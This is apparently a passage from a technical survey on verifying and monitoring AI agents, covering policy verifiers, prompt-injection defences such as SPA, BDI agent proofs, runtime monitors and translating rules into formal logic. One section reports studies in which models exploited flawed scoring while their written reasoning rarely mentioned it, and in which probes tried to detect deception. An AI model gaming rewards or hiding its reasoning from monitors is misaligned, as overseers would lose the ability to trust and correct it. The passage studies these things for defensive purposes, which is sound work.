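*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) verifies a policy instead of a plan. A language model turns a request such as "the agent cannot email people outside the company" into a Python function and a set of formal conditions, and asks the user about ambiguities. The system tests the function, then uses the proof tool Nagini to show that it meets the conditions. The function then monitors the agent as it works.

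The proof covers only the function. A language model wrote the conditions, so the user has to confirm that they are right. Another call to a language model extracts the function's inputs from the agent's text, and this step can go wrong too. VeriGuard's instructions to the model include an example request to email "alex@example.com and Dona Jhonson". The example's answer lists two email addresses, although the request contains only one. A verified function would then approve or reject an invented address.

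On a benchmark of attacks on agents, VeriGuard reduced the attack success rate to zero with all four models tested. A simpler guardrail that used a language model to judge each action, with no code or proof, did the same. However, VeriGuard disrupted legitimate work less. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks with VeriGuard, compared with 40.2% under the simpler guardrail.

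*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) checks where a plan's data comes from. Suppose an agent saves an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account, and the next day the user asks it to pay the invoice. The agent could follow the right steps and still pay the attacker. SPA therefore labels each value by how secret and how trustworthy it is, and keeps the labels when it stores the value. Before running a plan, it checks that no secret reaches a tool that lacks permission to receive it, and that no untrusted value influences a tool that requires trusted input.

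The model writes one complete plan per request, using only six kinds of step, and a simple interpreter carries it out exactly. The model never sees tool results or stored values, so hidden instructions in the invoice cannot change the plan. SPA also does not let the model retry if the plan fails. Girrens and Wang argue that repeated attempts would let it adjust an unsafe plan until the verifier accepted it. For Soteria, this worry applies only to what the rules leave out, because a sound verifier rejects a plan that breaks a rule however many times the model tries.

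SPA's checks cut the success rate of one AgentDojo attack to zero, and to 0.2% on a version with several requests in a row. They also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. Paying a bill or answering an email requires acting on outside information, and SPA rejects many plans that do this.

In these systems, the verifier checks the same plan or function that the agent uses. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, instead started from plans in ordinary English. A language model translated each plan into input for the model checker NuSMV and the plan's goal into temporal logic. NuSMV then checked whether the translated plan reached the goal.

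Checking plans with NuSMV was less accurate than asking the language model directly. GPT-5 judged 99.6% of plans correctly on its own and 95.9% with the model checker, and the second figure leaves out the 6.9% of cases that ended without a verdict. For GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 80% to 52%. Some of GPT-5's translations also passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan. NuSMV can be right about the formal model it receives, but nobody has proved that this formal model matches the English plan. Newer language models may translate better, but the proof would still apply only to the translation.

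### Language models and learning inside BDI agents

The plan library that makes BDI agents verifiable is tedious to write. In *Generalised BDI Planning*, Meneguzzi, Pereira and Oren trace the practice of writing plans by hand to the limits of planning technology when programmers built the first BDI systems. Researchers have since tried several other ways to obtain plans.

A tool can derive an agent's plans from logic before the agent starts. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* uses a logic that can state what a group of agents can achieve whatever anyone else does. For example, the formula ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩F *p* means that group *A* has a strategy that eventually makes *p* true. In the test case, two agents on a small grid must reach a treasure and mine it together, though they may not know their own or each other's starting positions.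 A model checker finds a strategy for each combination of things the agents might not know, and the tool turns these strategies into plans. Doing this during the game would be too slow, so the tool does it in advance, and the finished plan library stays fixed.

*Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* (Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues, 2025) extends AgentSpeak(L) so that a language model can generate plans for the agent. Such an agent's plan library may grow after the agent was last formally verified.

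A learned component can also choose among existing plans. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, in which developers write the plans in a restricted form of English. A language model decides whether the agent's beliefs satisfy a plan's condition. It is trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. If the condition is "there is an obstacle ahead" and the agent believes "a pallet is blocking the aisle", the model should find that the plan applies. Developers can still inspect every plan, but they rely on a neural network to judge whether its condition is met.

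*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends letting generative models suggest beliefs and draft plans, while explicit rules govern whether the agent adopts, continues or revises them. Soteria's verifier is one example of such a rule. Agiollo and Omicini warn, however, that many builders of language-model agents treat explicit beliefs, goals and intentions as unnecessary. They think this makes the systems harder to engineer properly.

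### Which proofs survive a changed library

How much of an earlier proof remains valid depends on the change:

| Change | What still holds | What someone must check again |
|---|---|---|
| A learned component chooses among the existing plans | Properties proved for every possible choice | Properties that relied on a fixed priority |
| A sub-plan gets new steps but keeps its contract | Proofs about the plans that invoke it | The new steps |
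| The library gains a plan | Proofs about a separate monitor or about the language itself | Properties of the whole agent |
| A tool or physical action starts to behave differently | Proofs that do not depend on it | Its contract, and every proof that relies on that contract |

A model checker can handle a learned choice as AJPF handles unknown inputs, by exploring every option. In the example of the robot with two plans, a learned selector might choose to follow the path despite an obstacle, so the proof fails. But if the programmer changes the guard on the path-following plan to "a path and no obstacle", only the stopping plan applies when there is an obstacle, and the proof holds whatever the selector has learned. Properties about what eventually happens are harder to guarantee, because a selector could keep choosing other plans forever.

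Adding a plan is riskier. If the robot had started with only the stopping plan, a language model could introduce the same error by adding the path-following plan with a higher priority. Checking only the new plan would miss the error. Proofs about monitors and about LLMbda avoid this problem because they do not depend on the plans.

Contracts can limit how much needs rechecking. In *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) consider a Mars rover whose usual way of moving between two points stops working. The rover would look for a replacement, such as another route, or learn a new description of what the action does. They assume that a changed plan normally needs to be verified again, but suggest that the whole system may not need reverifying if the new action achieves the results of the old one. They leave the exact conditions to future work.

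Standard reasoning about contracts supplies most of the answer. If the old action has precondition *P* and postcondition *Q*, and the new one has *P*′ and *Q*′, the replacement is safe for proofs that use only the contract when

*P* ⇒ *P*′ and (*P* ∧ *Q*′) ⇒ *Q*

The new action must be usable whenever the old one was and achieve at least as much. Stringer and colleagues also mention actions that only partly achieve the old results, but these would fail the second condition. The new action must also have no side effects that matter to another property. For example, a detour may bring the rover to the right place but leave it without enough power to return.

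Some rules also apply across several plans. Two of Soteria's sub-plans could each obey a rule of one refund per customer, but a plan that invoked both would break it. The verifier uses only the sub-plans' contracts, so it could miss this unless the contracts include the refunds. The monitor could catch it because it checks the whole trace.

Rechecking also takes time, and AJPF is far too slow to check a new plan for the simulated aircraft in flight. Soteria can check plans during a conversation because its plans are short, have no loops and rely on contracts for everything else. Where learning from failure would be dangerous, as with a drone, Stringer and colleagues suggest a controlled stop instead of trying to recover. For a drone in the air, that stop would also need a plan verified in advance.

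## Whether the agent's beliefs and assumptions are true

A guarantee about what an agent does "given its beliefs" is only as reliable as those beliefs. How much this matters depends on how often the beliefs are wrong and whether anyone would notice when the proof's assumptions about the world no longer hold.

### How an assumption enters a proof

Dennis's cruise-control agent has four true-or-false inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car has reached the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. With no assumptions, AJPF has to try all sixteen combinations each time the car acts. The property is

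□(**B** safe → □◇(**B** safe ∨ **B** braking))

Once the car has believed that it is safe to accelerate, then at any point after that, it will still eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. The property covers only runs in which the car believes at some point that it is safe, because the agent brakes only when it loses that belief.

Ferrando and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, repeated the check with two assumptions: the driver never presses both pedals at once, and accelerates only when it is safe. As worded, these exclude six of the sixteen combinations. The saving is larger than that suggests, because the search branches again at every action:

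| Assumptions about the driver | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,906 | 32 min 17 s |
| Both | 1,677 | 8 min 22 s |

The faster proof is weaker because it covers only cars whose drivers behave this way. To show why this matters, the researchers removed a feature of the original agent that overrode drivers who accelerated in unsafe conditions. They removed it because many people think a car should not overrule its driver. The property was still true under the assumptions but false without them, because a driver who kept accelerating could prevent the car from ever braking. In a motorway simulator, such a driver could make the car crash even though it had been verified under the assumptions.

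### Watching the assumptions in operation

The researchers' remedy is to write the assumptions as a single *trace expression*, which describes the sequences of events that may occur. Software turns this expression into both the environment that AJPF explores and a runtime monitor. During operation, the monitor receives each change in the agent's inputs and each action, and reports a violation if the expression does not allow the next event.

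When the simulated driver accelerated in unsafe conditions, the monitor logged the violation immediately but did not prevent the crash. Dennis does not prescribe a response to violations, but mentions logging them, handing control to a person or entering a fail-safe mode. Like the braking robot's fallback, a fail-safe mode would need enough time and road to work.

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, designed a more readable language for assumptions and ran the cruise-control check again. This time the assumptions reduced the search from 7,378 states to 2,947. One of them was new. It required the driver to have accelerated at some point before the car reached the speed limit. This is an odd assumption, because cruise control is meant to bring the car up to the limit by itself. If it did so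 before the driver accelerated, the monitor would report a violation during normal driving.

The alarm means only that the proof no longer applies. The violation itself may not be dangerous. The 2018 paper notes, for example, that pressing both pedals might do no harm.

Some agents can't be checked without assumptions. Ferrando and colleagues also verified an agent that drives a simulated Mars rover around four waypoints. AJPF ran out of memory without assumptions, but with nine it finished in 51 seconds after exploring 10,438 states. One assumption was that a command to open the camera mast always leads the agent to believe that the mast is open. When the researchers made the mast fail, the monitor reported a violation only when the rover issued its next command, to turn its wheels, because until then the belief might just have been late.

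The monitor took less than a millisecond per event on average in both cases, so speed is not a problem. But like any runtime monitor, it cannot detect the failure of a liveness assumption, such as the rubble-lifting robot's assumption that the rubble will eventually appear clear.

The more serious limit is that the monitor checks only the agent's inputs, which can be wrong about the world. If the sensor software reports "safe" while a lorry is standing in the lane, the inputs satisfy every assumption and the monitor raises no alarm. This kind of monitoring detects unexpected patterns of beliefs, but to detect a false belief, an engineer needs an independent source of information, such as a second sensor of a different type.

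### Two proofs about a vehicle platoon

Assumptions also connect proofs about different components. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) verifies the procedures for joining and leaving a platoon, a line of vehicles in which a person drives the first and the rest follow automatically. To join in the middle, a car sends a request to the lead vehicle. The lead vehicle tells another car to open a gap of about 17 metres, then sends its agreement to the joining car. The joining car's driver changes lanes by hand, and then the automatic speed and steering controls take over.

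AJPF has no clocks and is too slow to check a whole platoon. UPPAAL can do both, but it does not run the agent's program. The researchers therefore used each tool for part of the problem:

| Tool | What it examined | One result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AJPF | The real program of one agent | A car that never believes it has the leader's agreement never starts to change lanes | about 12 hours |
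| UPPAAL | Timed automata for a leader and three cars | If a car has received the agreement, the neighbouring car has made room | under 3 seconds |

A theorem combines the results. For two vehicles, let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be the agents' programs, *V*₁ and *V*₂ timed models of the vehicles, and *C* a timed model of their communications. A prime (′) marks a simplified version, and ∥ means "running together with". Suppose that:

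- *V*₁′ ∥ *A*₁ ∥ *C*′ satisfies the agent properties φₐ, and so does *V*₂′ ∥ *A*₂ ∥ *C*′;
- *V*₁ ∥ *A*₁′ ∥ *C* ∥ *A*₂′ ∥ *V*₂ satisfies the timing properties φₜ.

Then the full system *V*₁ ∥ *A*₁ ∥ *C* ∥ *A*₂ ∥ *V*₂ satisfies both.

The simplified vehicles and communications have no time limits, so a message that must arrive within three seconds becomes one that arrives eventually. These simplified versions allow everything the timed versions allow and more, so a property that holds in all their runs also holds in the timed system. The simplified agents have no beliefs or goals but send the same messages and commands. The theorem assumes that an agent's reasoning takes no time, so removing it does not affect the timing.

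The weak point is the simplified agent, which the researchers built by hand. They derived formulas from its behaviour and checked them on the real program, which is decent evidence that the two match. But Dennis reports that the simplified agent leaves out unusual cases, such as receiving an agreement that the car never requested. The theorem applies only if both versions behave identically, so those cases must never arise.

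Dennis concludes from the two results that a car never starts to join unless its neighbour has made room. This also assumes that a car believes it has the leader's agreement only if the leader sent it. A forged message could make the conclusion false without contradicting either proof. The verified program also has no procedure for delayed messages. Kamali and colleagues left it out because AJPF could not verify any property with it included. The combined proof therefore relies on the radio link and does not cover what the cars should do when it is slow.

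The timing results depend on engineers' estimates, such as 15 to 25 seconds for a lane change. UPPAAL showed that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds. The times given for the individual steps add up to only 30 to 70 seconds, so the automata must include other delays, which the paper does not explain.

*Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) presents a later version that adds reasoning about space. It distinguishes a vehicle's "reservation", the road space it needs to operate safely, from a "claim" on space in another lane. The claim becomes a reservation once the vehicle decides that changing lanes is safe, and that decision, too, depends on accurate information about the other lane.

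### Contracts for a search-and-rescue rover

In the platoon, a theorem written for that system joined the proofs. For a rover that searches a disaster area, Dennis describes a more general form of assume-guarantee reasoning. Each module has a contract that lists its inputs, the variables it may change, what it assumes and what it guarantees. Two rules connect the contracts:

- If a module receives an input while its assumption holds, it eventually produces an output and its guarantee holds. Facts about variables it may not change stay as they were.
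- A module's output reaches every module connected to it.

The rover has two BDI agents. The goal agent chooses where to go, using signals from a heat sensor, and the plan agent chooses a route and keeps track of the battery. When the battery is low, the argument runs as follows:

1. The plan agent believes the battery is low and the target is not the charger, so it tells the goal agent to recharge.
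2. The goal agent makes the charger the target.
3. The route planner returns only routes that include the target.
4. The plan agent tells the control system to follow one of them.

From the contracts, the researchers proved that if every route is too long for the remaining power, the rover will eventually have a plan to go to the charger, unless no route to it exists. (The printed formula ends with "some route exists" instead of "no route exists", apparently by mistake.)

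The evidence for the contracts varies. AJPF checked the agents' programs, while the planner proof is about a model of its algorithm. Dennis acknowledges that the proof about the goal agent covered only particular positions, although the agent's contract covers all positions. The system-level theorem therefore assumes more than the proofs about the system's components have shown.

The first contract rule also implicitly assumes that the battery level stays constant while the planner works, but a moving rover keeps using power. The whole argument also starts from a belief about the battery. If the gauge is faulty, the rover could run out of power even though both agents and the planner met their contracts.

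### Adding up the ways to fail

If an assumption sometimes fails, it helps to know how often. In *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018) let a programmer attach probabilities to a BDI agent's inputs and to the results of its actions. Their example is a boat that searches for mines. If the sea becomes too rough, the boat waits for its operators, who have a 0.6 probability of telling it to continue. A probabilistic model checker found that the boat had at least a 64% chance of completing its mission within 100 steps. Building the model took 38 seconds and checking it took two. A probability like this is closer to what a certifier needs than a yes or no, but its accuracy depends on the probabilities the programmer supplied.

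A simpler calculation needs no model of the mission. Take a system in which learned components supply the beliefs and a hand-written layer makes the decisions. Suppose that nothing harmful happens as long as the relevant beliefs are true, every action passes through the layer, the layer follows its rules, the machine does what it is told, and the rules allow only harmless actions. Any harm then requires at least one of these to fail, so

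P(harm) ≤ P(wrong belief) + P(unmediated action) + P(decision error) + P(failed execution) + P(wrong rule)

The bound holds even if the failures tend to occur together.

Here is an example with invented numbers for a warehouse robot, per million encounters with an obstacle:

| Failure | At first | After a perfect decision proof | After halving missed obstacles instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
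| Unmediated action | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Decision error | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Failed execution | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong rule | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Bound on harm** | **1,081** | **1,031** | **581** |

The proof removes one term from the bound but lowers it by less than 5%, because most of the bound comes from perception errors. Halving the number of missed obstacles would lower it by 46%. If the robot met 200 obstacles a day, the daily bound would still be about 20% after the proof. The true risk is probably lower, since not every missed obstacle leads to a collision. But by the 3/*n* bound, a tester would need about 3,000 encounters without a miss to support a miss rate of 1,000 per million.

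For an airline's language-model agent, bad decisions can be a bigger problem than false beliefs. In the tests of Agent-C, GPT-5 broke a rule in nearly 29% of runs on airline tasks without the monitor, and in none with it. The agent gets its information about bookings from a database. If the database were wrong in one run in 1,000, runs with a broken rule would be nearly 300 times as common as runs with a wrong record. The objection that a guarantee is only as good as the agent's beliefs is therefore strong for a robot that has to recognise pallets, but much weaker for a software agent with good records.

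### A three-layer proposal

Bensalem and colleagues would build this kind of accounting into the design of language-model agents. Each plan passes through three layers of checks, as in their example of a care-home robot that visits residents:

| Layer | When it acts | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before any observation of the world | The user's intent, policy and ethics | Rejects a plan to enter rooms during rest hours |
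| Operational | After sensing, before movement | Whether conditions are ones the robot is certified for | Blocks a visit to Room 15 during a clinical procedure |
| Functional | During movement | Physical limits such as force and distance | Stops when a resident enters the corridor |

Each layer has a probabilistic contract. If its assumption holds, its guarantee holds with a stated probability, and that guarantee provides the next layer's assumption.

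Bensalem and colleagues argue that safe deployment requires at least three layers because the necessary information arrives at three different times. The robot cannot detect whether a room is in use until it looks, or measure how hard its arm presses until the arm moves. This justifies checking at several times but does not clearly justify three separate layers, since one program could make all the checks, each at the right time. They reply that such a program would really be three layers with hidden boundaries, which makes their claim close to true by definition.

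The division also suits robots better than software agents. The paper places Agent-C in the user layer, which is supposed to act before the agent observes anything, but Agent-C's rules depend on records the agent looks up during the task, such as who owns an order. An agent that only changes bookings also has no movement for a functional layer to control.

To illustrate the arithmetic, the paper supposes that the three guarantees hold with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. It calculates the chance that all three hold in four ways:

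| Calculation | What the paper calls it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 | lower bound | 0.770 |
| The same, plus 0.02 for each pair of layers that may fail together | lower bound | 0.830 |
| The same, minus 0.004 for all three failing together | exact | 0.826 |
| 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, using each layer's chance given that the earlier ones hold | exact | 0.857 |

The result of 0.770 is the sum bound in another form, since it equals 1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08). The other results cannot all be right, because a lower bound of 0.830 cannot exceed an exact value of 0.826. The formula that gives 0.830 is an upper bound, since it counts as safe a run in which all three layers fail.

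The two "exact" values should also agree, but they differ because their inputs conflict. If the operational guarantee holds in 94% of the runs in which the user guarantee holds, both guarantees must fail in 4.3% of all runs, not 2%.

The underlying probability theory is sound, and correcting the numbers would fix these errors, but real numbers are harder to get. Bensalem and colleagues call their figures illustrative and describe the formulas as a target for certification, not as ready for deployment. Layers that use the same language model may also have a common cause of failure. Even the most favourable result, 0.857, means about one task in seven goes wrong.

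### What counts as a language model's belief

All of this assumes that someone can say what the agent believes. For a BDI agent this is easy, because its beliefs are entries in a list and its guards read that list. Luckcuck and colleagues propose, but have not built, an "explainer" that uses the same entries. If an operator asks why a rover went to Waypoint C instead of Waypoint B, the explainer would look up the belief that there was an obstacle and the plan it triggered. If an inspector asks why the rover can't go to Waypoint X, the agent would try out the instruction without acting on it, and the explainer would report what stopped it. Its answers would come from the data that determined the choice.

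A language model has no such list of beliefs. Trusted records, the reasoning the model writes before it acts, or patterns inside the network could replace it. To support a "never knowingly" guarantee, the substitute must be readable when the agent acts, and the action must depend on it.

A model's written reasoning is easy to read, but its action may not depend on it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. The researchers also trained models on six tasks with flawed scoring. The models came to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the tasks their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

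More encouragingly, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same year that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when a task was hard enough that they had to work through it in writing. Both results concern models that are now old, and current ones may behave differently. But cancelling a booking without consent takes little reasoning, so a model could do it without writing anything revealing. A monitor should block the action if the model writes "the customer hasn't agreed, but I'll go ahead", though the absence of such a statement does not show that the model was unaware that the customer hadn't agreed.

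Researchers can also look inside the network with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to recognise a property from the network's internal activity. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested probes for deception on Llama 3.3 70B. A probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses when its threshold was set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations. They still judged this insufficient as a robust defence. Earlier, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes trained to tell true sentences from false ones could fail when the sentences contained "not". A probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanied truth in its training examples. Probe results can support a claim that an agent rarely commits knowing violations in certain tests, but they cannot prove that it never does.

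That leaves trusted records, which are readable and which a monitor can make decisive. Write **R** *f* for "the trusted records contain *f*". For the rule about partly used tickets, the property is

□(**A** cancel → **R** not_flown)

The agent cancels a reservation only if the records show that the customer has not flown any part of it. This rule has the same form as the rule that a car accelerates only when it believes it is safe to do so, and the transfer result proves that it holds for any language model. The rule also requires the agent to refuse when information is missing, which the general "never knowingly" formula does not.

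However, the guarantee covers only what the records show, not everything the model has been told. Suppose a customer mentions in the chat that she took the first flight this morning, but the airline's database has not been updated. The records still list the flight as not flown, so the monitor allows the cancellation, even though the model has been told that she flew. The agent may therefore have broken the rule knowingly, in the ordinary sense of the word.

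A probe or a monitor that reads the model's reasoning could be a useful additional alarm here. If it caught 95% of such cases in tests, and real conversations resembled the test ones, it would remove 95% of their contribution to the wrong-belief term.

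## Whether the formal rules say what was meant

An airline's monitor can have perfect records and still enforce the wrong rule. A proof can even make the error harder to find, because people have less reason to keep examining a verified component. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance, and regard specification as the bottleneck in making language-model agents safe.

A formal rule can fail to express its author's meaning for four reasons. It may contain a term with no fixed meaning, lack an exception that nobody wrote down, conflict with another rule, or be a bad translation of a good sentence. Language models now help with translation, but the other three problems exist before anyone writes a formula.

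### Where the meaning gets lost

The Highway Code requires drivers to be considerate. RoTRA, the program that advises cars about the Code, passes this duty on to the car without defining it. Lawyers call such terms open-textured, meaning that some cases are clear but no test settles the rest. A programmer could substitute something measurable, such as a two-second gap, but a proof would then show only that the car keeps the gap, not that it is considerate. Collenette and colleagues suggest that following the Code's more specific advice goes some way towards being considerate. That advice isn't always enough, because Rule 113 lets a car drive without headlights at night on a lit street, which would worry other drivers.

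English law leaves some terms open on purpose. Negligence, as Sartor and colleagues explain, means failing to act as a reasonable person would. A court applies that standard after the event, using the facts of the case, but a car's decision rules have to define what is reasonable before the car moves.

Rules can also have unwritten exceptions. Webster and colleagues do not assume that the Rules of the Air are complete or even consistent, and they note that breaking one is sometimes the safest course. Collenette and colleagues think a driver may set aside nearly all of the Highway Code's rules if it is ethically necessary. A programmer can add an exception to a formula by changing □(situation → action) to □(situation ∧ ¬exception → action), but only after someone has thought of the exception. Until then, an agent that has been proved to always obey the rule will do the wrong thing in the exceptional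 case.

Conflicts can be hard to see because two rules may be compatible almost all the time. Take simplified versions of two rules for aircraft:

□(head_on → turn_right) and □(near_aerodrome → ¬turn_right)

Together they imply □¬(head_on ∧ near_aerodrome), so an aircraft can obey both only if it never meets another head-on near an aerodrome, and it cannot control whether that happens. If an engineer checks an agent against both rules, the check fails and exposes the conflict. But if the engineer assumes that other aircraft obey both rules, the model checker leaves out every run with such an encounter, and the proof may succeed without covering those encounters.

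When rules conflict, Tether, the monitor for terminal commands, blocks an action if any matching rule forbids it. This is sensible for file uploads, but would not help an aircraft that has to turn one way or the other.

The 500-foot rule for VEC123, the simulated aircraft, seems to contain a translation error. The formula is meant to apply only in flight, so it excludes waiting at the ramp, taxiing out, taking off, landing and taxiing in. But it does not exclude holding at the runway, lining up or waiting for take-off, which also happen on the ground. If an aircraft receives a 500-foot alert while queuing for the runway, the formula as written requires it to eventually begin an emergency manoeuvre. The error may be harmless if the sensor never raises the alert on the ground. However, the agent passed the check, and a successful check would not reveal the missing phases.

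### How well language models translate

Dantas and colleagues cite results on the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) to support their claim about specification. People use PDDL to describe problems to a planner, a program that searches for actions leading from a starting state to a goal. A domain file lists the possible actions and the kinds of facts that can be true, and a problem file gives the objects, the starting state and the goal.

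In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) gave language models a domain file and an English description of a problem, and asked them to write the problem file. The problems involve stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms or painting floor tiles. Some descriptions list every fact, while others only summarise the task, for instance as turning each tower of blocks upside down.

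A file can be valid and solvable by a planner but still describe the wrong problem. If the description puts block 3 on block 2 and the model writes "block 2 on block 3", the tower comes out upside down. To catch such errors, Zuo and colleagues wrote a program that compares each file with a correct one. It turns both into graphs of objects and facts, adds any facts that the goal implies, and looks for a way to pair up the objects that makes the graphs identical. With three blocks, for example, "1 on 2, and 2 on 3" implies that block 3 is on the table, so the result is the same whether or not the file includes that fact.

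GPT-4o produced valid syntax 96.1% of the time and a problem that a planner could solve 94.4% of the time, but the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best model with extra training for the task, a version of Gemma 2, got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. Part of the gap arose because the models kept sorting objects into types, as published versions of these domains often do, even when the domain file in the prompt had no types.

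These were early results, and newer models do far better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, used 60 problems from Planetarium and 60 from AutoPlanBench, another benchmark, in the same three domains. A model could revise its file up to twice after feedback from a planner and other checks. A few runs timed out. Among the rest, these shares had the right meaning:

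| Model | Planetarium | Planetarium, with a worked example | AutoPlanBench | AutoPlanBench, with a worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27% | 42% | 84% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4.1-mini's 27% is close to GPT-4o's original score, which suggests that the 60 Planetarium problems are not much easier than the full set. The chance to revise made little difference to the two stronger models, which were right at least 93% of the time on their first attempt. Sixty problems is a small sample, and by the 3/*n* bound even a perfect score is consistent with an error rate of up to 5%. Still, it is no longer fair to say that language models do this task correctly only one time in four.

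The task is also easy. *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out that Planetarium assumes fixed domains and covers only three. The model receives the vocabulary in advance, and each description has an agreed correct translation. No problem contains a word like "considerate" or depends on an exception that the description leaves out.

Results are less clear for problems with durations and quantities. The automatic checks accepted 93% to 100% of the files that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 wrote for these problems, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference file. A match requires the same objects, starting facts, goal and quantity to optimise. A file can fail to match and still be faithful to the description, so the true error rate is unknown.

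The evidence is older or weaker for temporal logic, the language of most proofs about BDI agents. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a specialised translator whose formulas were valid 93.7% of the time and had the right meaning 27.8% of the time. The general models in its comparison, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got the meaning right 7% to 15% of the time, but they date from 2024. A more lasting result is that automatic checks missed many wrong translations. The translator's formulas were valid, possible to satisfy and not trivial 86.2% of the time, so at least 58% passed all three checks but had the wrong meaning.

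### People, dialogue and translating back

The usual safeguard is for a person to review the rules clause by clause. This catches many errors, but Soteria's reviewers still had to correct some while auditing the results, and a team of specialists missed the gap in the 500-foot formula. None of these projects measured how many errors its reviewers missed.

Sartor and colleagues make review easier by writing rules in Logical English, so that a lawyer or driving instructor can read the text that the computer runs. They try to keep each rule close to the Code's wording. But they expect phrases such as "take extra care" to need additional common-sense rules, which a reviewer could not check against the Code.

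A language model could also do the reviewing. Rosa and colleagues compared their language-model critic's verdicts with their own on 24 files. The verdicts matched on 13, which is little better than tossing a coin. The critic accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. In the main experiments the critic was GPT-4.1-mini, so a stronger model may well do better.

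*SCP-NL2TL* (2026) describes a check that uses one prompt to translate the formula back into an English sentence. With a second prompt, a model scores how well that sentence matches the original instruction, including its logical structure and time limits. This could catch a deadline that the formula omits, but not an exception that the original instruction omits, because the exception would be missing from both sentences.

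If a rule is ambiguous, someone should ask the person who wrote it what it means. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, took a step in this direction by letting models decline to translate a goal. Employees at their company, most of whom had no experience with PDDL, wrote 90 informal goals. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the domain provided. They prompted the model to give a brief explanation if a goal was too ambiguous or the domain lacked the necessary terms.

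Six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly, but each still wrote formulas for two to four of the 45 goals that had no correct formula. These are the dangerous errors, because the user receives a valid goal and no warning. They were more common before the researchers added examples of goals that cannot be expressed. Balyo and colleagues did not check whether the models' explanations were right or let the models ask follow-up questions. Rosa and colleagues also leave dialogue to future work. Dialogue is probably the best remedy for ambiguity that someone notices, but these studies do not test it.

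### Testing a policy against simpler statements

Another approach is to leave the detailed policy alone and ask whether it guarantees something simpler. In Tether, a query consists of a policy Π, a starting state *S*₀ and a description of a bad state. The policy passes if

for every sequence of actions *α* that Π allows, ¬bad(the state after *α*, starting from *S*₀)

Sistla and colleagues used queries of this kind to prove the seven properties of Tether's policy, so a reviewer can argue about seven sentences instead of the whole policy. If a proof fails, a language model searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the bad state, so the author can see what went wrong.

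This improves on reading the rules one by one because it covers their combined effect. However, all seven properties are prohibitions, so a policy that refused every action would satisfy them. The properties also depend on labels, so they don't protect a secret file that nobody labelled as secret.

A policy therefore also needs tests on actions it should allow. In 57 of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, the agent had edited protected files or contacted outside hosts that its task did not mention. Sistla and colleagues count these runs as false alarms but also say that Tether was right to block them. A developer whose software installation failed might disagree, and no proof could determine who was right.

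### From instructions to Cedar policies

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, try to automate the whole process. Their system takes an agent's instructions, its tool definitions and a written policy, and produces rules in Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for stating which actions to permit. It works in a loop:

1. Software derives a schema from the tool definitions, so that rules can refer only to actions and data that exist.
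2. A language model writes the rules.
3. Cedar's own tools look for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect.
4. Another language model judges whether the rules match the original text.
5. If either check finds a problem, the first model tries again.

The researchers tested the system on recorded runs of agents that work with patients' medical records. The policy had 88 rules, 23 of which another team had already coded by hand. An agent that only looks things up gives most of these rules little to block, so the most informative runs are those in which it tried to change a record:

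| Recorded agents | Ordinary tasks: runs blocked | Malicious tasks: runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| With basic web requests | 89 of 89 | 34 of 34 |
| With purpose-built tools | 79 of 84 | 33 of 33 |
| With those tools and the hand-coded rules | 85 of 86 | 32 of 32 |

Mondl and colleagues take the high block rates as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the hand-coded ones do. They may be right, but a rule that banned every change to a record would also have scored 100% throughout, and their rules stopped almost every ordinary task that needed a change.

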